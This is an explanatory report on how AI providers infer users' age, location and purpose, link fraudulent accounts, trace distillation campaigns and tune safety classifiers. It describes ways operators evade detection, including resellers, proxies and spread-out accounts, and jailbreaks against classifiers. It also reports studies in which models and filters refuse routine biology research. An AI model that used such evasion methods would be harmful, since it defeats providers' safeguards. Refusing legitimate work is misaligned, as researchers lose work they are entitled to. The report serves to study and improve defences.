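Automated requests aren't tied to anyone's sleep. If a company's server sends a batch of documents to the model at 02:00 UTC every day, the busiest hour shows only when someone scheduled the job, not where they were. On the API, a provider may be unable to tell such a batch from requests typed by a person.

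AI agents make a user's working hours even harder to infer, because they can keep sending requests while the user sleeps. Suppose a developer sends ten requests an hour during a ten-hour day, while an agent sends 40 an hour around the clock. The hourly total varies only between 40 and 50. If the agent works steadily, a month of data would still show a small rise during the developer's day. But agents usually work in bursts. If the developer hands over a long task at 6 p.m. and the agent finishes at 3 a.m., the quiet hours begin at 3 a.m., even if the developer went to bed much earlier. A provider would do better to count only messages that a person typed, which it can often identify in its own apps.

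### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI infers users' ages partly from the topics they discuss and the hours they are active. It began rolling out the system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the owner discusses. The prediction can override a stated date of birth.

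Since August 2026, people whom the system classifies as under 18 have automatically received ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, and the chatbot must not imply that it has feelings.

The only published error rate is for minors whom the system takes for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system made this error about 12% of the time at some points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so the system would misclassify about 12 million of them if that rate held for the whole group. OpenAI has since had months to improve the system.

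There is no published rate for how often the system mistakes adults for minors. OpenAI chose to give users the safer version whenever the system is unsure, which reduces how often it treats minors as adults but increases how often it makes this mistake. Without the rate for adults, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the accounts in teen mode belongs to teenagers.

An adult in teen mode keeps their account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They verify it through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI receives the date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. Once Persona has confirmed someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many misjudged adults minded the extra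 step less than having to hand over more personal information to correct OpenAI's mistake.

OpenAI can tolerate many wrong guesses about age because each one does limited harm and most adults can correct it with a selfie. A wrong guess about country may lead to someone losing their whole account, and a selfie can't show which country they live in.

### From a trait to a jurisdiction

Predicting age is also simpler because OpenAI's rule depends on age, the trait the system estimates. A regional rule depends on where people are or who controls their company, but their writing mostly shows where they come from.

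If the Russian developer in Berlin leaves out "a" and "the" or asks Claude about recipes from home, that is as weak a sign of her location as a browser set to Russian. Many people in Latvia, Israel and Kazakhstan also speak Russian. Chinese script can mislead too. Simplified characters are standard in both mainland China and Singapore, and traditional characters are standard in both Taiwan, which OpenAI supports, and Hong Kong, which it doesn't.

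People also send text that isn't about themselves. A translator in Warsaw may paste in Russian contracts all day, and a student in Chicago may ask for help with Mandarin homework.

Such errors fall on a small group, and an overall error rate can hide that. Suppose a provider has 100,000 legitimate customers, of whom 2,000 write in Russian, and its classifier wrongly flags 1,000 people. Its false-positive rate is only 1%, but if the classifier relies on language, almost all of those 1,000 will be Russian speakers, so about half of the legitimate Russian-speaking customers will be flagged. Most of them will be emigrants, or members of Russian-speaking minorities who have never lived in Russia. To know whether its classifier treats emigrants fairly, a provider has to measure their error rate separately.

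Models can sometimes distinguish where a person was born from where they live now. Staab and colleagues scored place of birth and current location as separate traits, and GPT-4 did well on both. But the researchers could establish a birthplace with reasonable confidence for only 41 of the 520 users. When someone never mentions having moved, a model has little evidence except their writing style, which points to the country they left.

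The provider can reduce the error by giving more weight to evidence of where the user is now. If the developer in Berlin asks about German tax forms and complains about the U-Bahn, that should count for more than her grammar. Her working hours also help a little, since Berlin is one or two hours behind Moscow depending on the season, but many people start work two hours later than usual.

### Imitating another group

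People can also disguise these traits. Style is the easiest to change, because any good language model can rewrite a message in fluent American English. Millions of people do this every day because they want their emails to read well, so an absence of foreign habits proves nothing. As more requests come from agents, more of the text is written in the agent's style from the start.

The content of someone's writing is harder to disguise, as GPT-4's 55% score on comments without place names suggests. Those comments were old posts run through an automatic filter, and someone actively pretending to live in Singapore could hide their location better by inventing a life there. They would have to keep up the pretense in every conversation, including those in which they want useful answers about where they really are.

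Della Negra and colleagues call activity patterns hard to fake. That is reasonable for a forum with thousands of members, since no single member controls the overall pattern. But one person can keep unusual hours, and an operator who sends requests through software can choose when it runs.

Imitation can also shift blame onto someone else. In 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained traits of earlier North Korean malware, and some analysts at first suspected North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the program didn't match the rest of the file, because the attackers had forged it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The researchers detected the forgery because they could check one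 trait of the file against others. A provider that sees only a few short messages in Russian has much less to check.

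## Finding many accounts run by one operator

Many accounts are harder to disguise than one. Someone can give a single account a Singaporean address, phone number and bank card that all match, but a thousand accounts require a thousand of each, and the operator will probably reuse a card or laptop. Banks and payment companies have long looked for such reuse, because criminals who collect sign-up bonuses or spend from stolen cards also need many accounts.

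### Joining accounts into clusters

The method links any two accounts that share a card, a device, a network address or a pattern of use. Accounts connected directly or through others form a cluster, which a reviewer examines as a whole. *Account and promotion abuse*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, treats one device fingerprint on several accounts as a strong sign of abuse, especially if the accounts use different identities.

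Suppose a provider reviews any API account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day. These six stay below the limit.

| Account | Country | Active hours (UTC) | Requests a day | Card | Laptop at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 01:00–09:00 | 880 | 1 | P |
| B | Singapore | 01:00–09:00 | 910 | 2 | Q |
| C | Germany | 09:00–17:00 | 870 | 1 | R |
| D | Germany | 09:00–17:00 | 930 | 3 | Q |
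| E | Canada (Vancouver) | 17:00–01:00 | 890 | 2 | P |
| F | Canada (Vancouver) | 17:00–01:00 | 920 | 3 | S |

On its own, each account looks like a small business that keeps office hours in its own country. But A and C share a payment card, A and E a laptop, E and B a card, B and D a laptop, and D and F a card. These links connect all six accounts, even though C and F share nothing directly. Together the accounts send 5,400 requests a day, around the clock.

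The six accounts probably have one operator, but the cluster doesn't show that the operator is breaking a rule. A design firm with offices in Singapore, Berlin and Vancouver could produce the same table if head office paid the bills and one IT manager set up the accounts. That explanation would be much less likely if the six accounts gave the names of six unrelated companies, or all sent reworded versions of one question.

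Rhythm can link accounts that share no card or device. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built a system for Facebook that looks for accounts doing the same things at about the same time. Two actions match if they have the same target, such as a page that both accounts "like", and fall close together in time. The similarity of two accounts is

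matching actions / all distinct actions by either account.

If two accounts each took 100 actions and 60 of them match, their similarity is 60 / (100 + 100 − 60), or 0.43. The system links pairs above a threshold and groups the accounts that are connected. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. For each of the five uses they tried, staff checked a sample of the flagged accounts and found that at least 99% were malicious.

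That precision may not carry over to an AI provider. Someone who sells Facebook "likes" has to send many accounts to the page a customer paid to promote. A reseller's customers ask about unrelated things whenever they choose, so their accounts don't need to act together.

### Offices, universities and cloud platforms

Separate accounts often share traits for innocent reasons. Thousands of students can use one campus IP address, sign up in the first week of term and paste in the same homework on the same evening. People who use the same library computer can share a device fingerprint. Companies that rent servers from the same cloud platform have neighbouring IP addresses and often run identical software. A web agency in Warsaw may set up accounts for 30 clients and pay for them with its own card.

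Analysts give common traits less weight when linking accounts. Among *N* accounts, a trait that *k* of them share can count for log₂(*N*/*k*) bits, the same measure researchers use for device fingerprints. With a million accounts, a payment card shared by three counts for about 18 bits, and a campus address shared by 8,000 counts for about 7. Without these weights, the campus address would dominate the results, because it links about 32 million pairs of accounts and the card links only three.

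Even weak links can do damage, because they chain. If links fell at random and each account had an average of *c*, the share *s* of all accounts in the largest cluster would satisfy

*s* = 1 − e^(−*cs*).

If accounts are linked at random, no large cluster forms when the average is below one link per account. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains 58% of all accounts, and at two links, 80%. Real links aren't random, but a slightly looser threshold for linking accounts can still join most of a provider's customers into one meaningless group.

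As with the traits in a device fingerprint, a second kind of link between accounts adds evidence of a single operator only if it is independent of the first. Two students in the same computer room share an IP address, a device model and working hours because they study at the same place. A payment card shared by accounts that supposedly belong to strangers in different countries is much stronger evidence that one operator runs them.

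### Lessons from payment fraud

A bank can never check most of its alerts, and for most transactions it learns late or never whether they were fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) models these conditions using more than 75 million card transactions from a three-year period, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. An earlier sample published by the same research group has 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, so a classifier that approved every transaction would be 99.8% accurate but catch no fraud.

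In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' model of card fraud detection, investigators could check only 100 cards a day. They phoned the cardholders and learned within hours whether an alert was right. For all other transactions, the bank had to wait for customers to dispute a charge, which could take weeks, and it assumed that undisputed charges were genuine. The quick answers were few and covered only cases the classifier had already flagged. Training one classifier on the quick answers and another on the slow ones, then combining the two, produced more precise alerts than training one on all the data.

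This problem is harder for an AI provider. Cardholders complain about strange charges, but nobody complains that a reseller has passed their question to Claude, so the provider may never learn of the cases it misses. Bans give poor feedback too. A reseller that loses an account opens another, and a legitimate customer may move to a competitor, so the lack of a complaint doesn't show that the ban was right.

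Reviewing accounts in clusters makes better use of scarce reviewers, because one decision can settle hundreds of accounts, but a wrong decision can then affect hundreds of customers.

Opponents also change their methods once a detector works. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying Twitter accounts from 27 bulk sellers. They used these known fakes to build a classifier that found several million more, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Right afterwards, 90% of the accounts in new orders arrived already suspended, but two weeks later that share had fallen to 54%.

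### Anthropic's report of February 2026

The best-documented case at an AI provider involves distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's terms prohibit outsiders from using Claude this way to train competing models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

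| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
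| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, fewer than a programmer using a coding agent may send in a week. A limit on volume alone would have caught little of this activity, unless a few accounts sent most of the exchanges.

Individual requests could also look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which any office might send. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

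DeepSeek's accounts resembled the cluster in the table above. They shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that an operator was spreading the load to get more answers and avoid notice. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces text useful for training another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, so that its scores could be used to train the other model.

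Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### From a cluster to a name

Linking accounts shows that they share an operator, but naming that operator takes evidence connecting the accounts to a known person or organization. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three names, based on IP addresses, metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the addresses or describe the metadata, so outsiders can't check the identifications.

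Metadata that leads to a named researcher is unlikely to be a coincidence, though someone could have planted it. A match with MiniMax's product plans supports the other evidence but would be weak on its own, because AI companies release models so often that a burst of traffic will usually come before a release.

Correctly naming the company behind a group of accounts may not show who decided to use them. An account that a DeepSeek employee uses is not necessarily one that DeepSeek runs. AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's share of the campaigns was very likely the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. His article mainly disputes how much the campaigns achieved.

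Resellers make it even harder to link a cluster of accounts to whoever is responsible. Anthropic found that the laboratories bought access through commercial proxy services, which spread traffic over large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did not say how many of these accounts are included in its total of 24,000.

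In such a network, the shared cards and devices belong to the reseller, so they link a laboratory's requests to those of a student who wants help with an essay. Attributing the whole cluster to the laboratory would misattribute the student's requests. If the laboratory bought from three resellers, its traffic would also appear in three clusters with no card in common. To separate the customers, a provider has to look in the requests themselves for a behavioral fingerprint, a pattern of use that can distinguish a user or group. Anthropic built classifiers for such patterns and tools for finding coordinated accounts. It also tightened checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

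### Later accusations

Four months later, Anthropic reported a bigger case. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so the average account had about 26 exchanges a day. It began two months after Anthropic announced its new detection tools. Either the tools missed it for some time or Anthropic watched it to learn more, as it had apparently done with MiniMax, and the published dates are consistent with both.

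In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The six are the four already mentioned plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

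Other providers had seen similar activity. Just Security notes that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its logs. The agencies' advisory adds less independent support than it might seem, because Anthropic shares its indicators with the authorities.

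Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, so data from the two newer models could at most have gone into later versions. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

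Moonshot could have used "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model, as claimed, but it had little time. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left about 18 days to collect the data and train on it. MiniMax's quick switch in the earlier campaign shows that a laboratory that already has accounts can start collecting almost at once.

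### Warning signs and hidden penalties

The agencies advise providers to look for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests and for new accounts that reach their limits immediately. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists two more signs from the advisory: one account that logs in from many addresses and programs, and continuous use around the clock. The article attributes the 24-hour switch to Moonshot, whereas Anthropic attributed it to MiniMax, so the article either describes a second episode or confuses the two companies.

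These signs mostly point to one account with many users rather than many accounts with one operator. They also fit legitimate customers. A developer who leaves agents running overnight has no idle periods, and a company that moves a finished product to Claude may reach its limit on the first day. Paganini warns that companies whose employees share accounts may be flagged for heavy but legitimate use.

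The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. Successful appeals from customers who lose their accounts show the provider where its classifier goes wrong, but customers who never learn that they are under suspicion can't appeal, so the provider can go on making the same mistake indefinitely.

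### Replies and doubts

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but China's government denied the accusations. On 27 July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the charge unsupported by "any actual evidence" and accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had followed US ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

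The ministries did not address the accounts, the shared payment methods or the metadata, and could hardly have done so in detail because the evidence is secret. The US agencies claimed only that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which, as The Next Web points out, is a weaker claim than that it directed them.

Lambert accepts that the campaigns happened but doubts they mattered much. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have at most a negligible effect on a model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one of the training sets for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. But training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and much of the newest training requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Lambert concludes that distillation helped the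 Chinese laboratories but was not crucial.

If 150,000 exchanges are a minor experiment for a laboratory, as he argues, then Anthropic detected a group of accounts that was small relative to Anthropic's total traffic. It could do so either because its tools are sensitive or because DeepSeek was careless with its payment cards.

### The market behind the accounts

Qian (2026) argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic and the White House both misread the proxy networks as something Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. The networks serve a much larger market of students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. The services, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations", advertise openly on shopping sites and GitHub, where community lists rank them by price and reliability.

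The price is usually about one yuan, or roughly 15 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and sometimes only 5% of the official rate. In a July 2026 investigation, Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found similar prices of 5–15% of the official rate at a site that resells Claude. The site's operators had left a status page exposed that showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements for such services and considered them a fraction of the total.

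Nobody has measured the whole market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants resold Claude. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the market was expanding rapidly. Qian hints that the market may explain why Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April, though a rich city with many technology companies might well have ranked first anyway.

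Qian describes a supply chain in which different people obtain accounts, run the transfer station and sell to the final customers. Few of them deal with anyone beyond the next link. If a provider shuts down a station, its account suppliers and customers remain, and a new station can open within hours. Each new type of check has led to businesses that defeat it, such as selling accounts that have already passed an identity check.

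Resellers can charge so little partly because their accounts cost them little. Some draw on free credits for new customers, discounts for companies and universities, or flat-price subscriptions that they split among many users. Others use stolen cards. Free credits also attract large-scale fake sign-ups. At an AI video company, Okta counted over 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. Even the simplest clustering would reveal more than 400 attempts per address, but operators who spread their sign-ups over residential proxies leave no such pattern.

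### What cheap access says about misses

A low resale price suggests that bans cost resellers little. If Anthropic caught most of their accounts within days, they would have to keep buying new ones and would pass on the expense. But resellers have other ways to make money, so they may be able to charge little even if bans are expensive.

Some resellers sell a cheaper model under Claude's name. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at the German security institute CISPA, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test where the official version scored 84%. These customers never reach the model they paid for, so counting a reseller's users overstates how many people a provider has missed.

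Resellers can also sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from these sales, though nobody has verified how common they are. If they are common, a laboratory could get Claude's answers without opening an account or sending any unusual requests. The provider would see only ordinary customers asking ordinary questions, so clustering by prompt would not flag them.

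Large companies may not need a reseller to reach Claude. July reports, which Chang (2026) traces to the Financial Times in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described how Ant Group and ByteDance gained access through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic was expanding its detection and closing accounts that broke its rules. A subsidiary with one properly paid account on Microsoft's cloud breaks the ownership rule, but account linking doesn't test ownership and would find no cluster.

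Anthropic has published how many accounts it caught in these campaigns, but not what share of the total they were. It could estimate that share with test purchases like those in the Twitter study. Staff would buy access from resellers, send a distinctive question through each one and look in Anthropic's logs for the accounts that sent it. If they traced 50 accounts and the detection system had already flagged 20 of them, the system would be missing about 60% of the accounts behind those resellers. The sample would over-represent sellers who advertise, so the share missed could be quite different for private networks that serve a single laboratory.

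## Inferring purpose from what a user asks

Linking accounts exposes operators who need many of them. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a poison may need only one account, and can open it in their own name in a supported region. The provider then has little evidence of their purpose except the requests.

### Topic, use and purpose

The text of a request usually shows its topic, and an expert can often work out what the answer would enable someone to do. A particular user's purpose is harder to infer, because people with opposite aims can send the same words.

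*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to a model's refusals, pairs its test questions with an innocent motive and a harmful one. Someone who asks how to start a fire without matches may be planning a camping trip or want to burn evidence of a crime in a remote place. The question is the same in both cases, so even a model that understood it perfectly would have to guess the motive.

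Separating a request's topic from its possible uses is easier than inferring the user's purpose. A question about why the 1918 flu killed so many young adults concerns a deadly virus, but the answer wouldn't help anyone make one. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains classifiers to write down what the user is trying to do before they judge a request. Its instructions treat prompts about sensitive topics as usually safe and prompts that enable harm as harmful. But the classifier infers the user's aim only from the text, so if a user describes a convincing innocent project, it will probably record that project as the aim.

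In many biology cases, even a correct reading of a request doesn't establish the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A good answer to a question about growing a pathogen clearly helps someone grow it, but the text of the question doesn't establish whether that person is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

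A request to find flaws in a program doesn't reveal the user's purpose, because engineers and criminals both look for such flaws. Even a request for code that exploits a flaw doesn't show that the user is a criminal, because defenders also write such code to prove how serious the flaw is.

In some schemes, none of the model's answers would look harmful, even to an expert. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI report on people who used AI to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as millions of honest applicants do, and only their false identities made the applications fraudulent.

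Researchers can test whether a model responds to a user's stated purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains sets of prompts that keep the task, subject and level of detail the same but vary the apparent intent from benign to ambiguous to malicious. The ideal model helps fully with the benign version, gives limited help with the ambiguous one, and refuses or redirects the malicious one. But someone with a harmful purpose can send the benign version, so a model with a perfect score would still help users who lie convincingly about their intent.

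### From written rules to a classifier

Because purpose is hard to infer, providers mostly build classifiers that judge topic and use. Anthropic starts from what it calls a constitution, a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. A language model generates example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains a smaller model to tell them apart. Generated examples are useful because real examples of weapons research are rare, and because Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

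The first published version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), guarded a Claude model against questions about chemical weapons. It led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and increased the computation required by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures. The old system judged questions and answers separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new system checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

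To save money, Anthropic also put a small classifier in front of a more accurate one that costs about three times as much. The small classifier reads everything and passes on the most suspicious 10% or so. If the accurate classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the pair costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

less than half as much as running the accurate one on all traffic. The small classifier can be very sensitive, because its false alarms only lead to a second check and not to a refusal.

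The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a formula that reads the main model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe's estimate that an exchange is harmful is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · *a* + *b*.

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are weights learned from the labelled examples. In training, Anthropic averages *z* over a run of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated *a*.

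Anthropic ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of it. Since nearly all traffic is innocent, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results apply to a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction, that few ordinary users are interested in.

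Probes also seem to work on cybersecurity, where innocent and harmful requests are more alike. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a language model that read only the text caught 72.7%. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. That limit is a hundred times the rate in Anthropic's trial, though the trial covered a different kind of traffic.

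### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold. Suppose a provider tests its biology classifier on 1,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Block if the score is above | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts false positives by 85%, but it also lets through 15 harmful requests instead of two. A better classifier could cut false positives without missing more harmful requests. Someone who sees only the middle column can't tell whether the threshold was raised or the classifier improved.

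Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the weapons classifiers by first limiting false positives. They typically chose a threshold at which the classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well it resisted attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic focused first on reducing misses. It flags a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which reduces the chance that a harmful request scores just below the threshold.

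The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique that led to the June order in this category, since it produced only routine defensive work. However, the margin also blocks users' ordinary requests that fall inside it.

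The same trade-off appears when the model itself refuses requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

### The block on biology

At its launch in June, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a small set of questions related to biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. Without special training, the underlying model was better than specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic released the model with a crude classifier rather than delay the release by weeks or months to build a more precise one.

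The results could be absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, which triggered a switch to the weaker model. A day or so later, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure averages over all users, including the many who never ask about biology or security. The classifiers would have blocked a biologist in most working sessions.

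On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

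The announcement doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the change, the share of the remaining fallbacks that came from legitimate users, or, most importantly, the miss rate. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, so it must have test results, but it published none. As in the table above, an 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or a higher threshold. Anthropic's account suggests some of both, since it describes a classifier that distinguishes better and a boundary moved to let more through.

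Anthropic also counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content that the rules don't mean to block. If a vaccine researcher asks a virology question and gets Opus 5 instead, the classifier has worked as intended, even though it has stopped a legitimate user. A provider that counts this way can lower its false-positive rate by writing broader rules. Anthropic uses the same definition for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

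### How often legitimate researchers are refused

Independent tests measure refusals as a user would see them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached data file shows that it is a toxin.

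Sixteen combinations of model and agent software, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each received every task three times. Depending on the combination, they refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused both kinds most often.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model considered the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were reacting to the wording of requests rather than the underlying biology.

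The comparison exaggerates how badly the filters do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote the hazardous ones to avoid it. The test shows that a filter can block an antivenom project and allow a hazardous request about a toxin, but it doesn't show what share of all biologists' requests the filters refuse.

Asking models to judge whether a task was acceptable, instead of doing it, helped only a little. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok recognised 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%, but GPT-5.5 also wrongly refused more routine tasks, 20% instead of 4% in one set-up. *BioTIER* (2026) criticises the usual policies of either refusing broad areas of biology or allowing nearly everything, and favours refusals aimed at the most dangerous knowledge.

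Providers' own figures can look much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the Claude.ai app. The test covers 16 areas of Anthropic's general usage policy, but not laboratory research. It probably doesn't count a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it in Fable 5's place, which would explain how the refusal rate can be so far below the share of sessions with a fallback.

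### What gets through

Anthropic has published more about misses in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use a probe to screen all traffic and a second classifier to judge what the probe flags. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges, added examples that imitate jailbreaks, and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks. On a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The model did not try to disguise its actions, so the test measures how well the safeguards recognise undisguised hacking.

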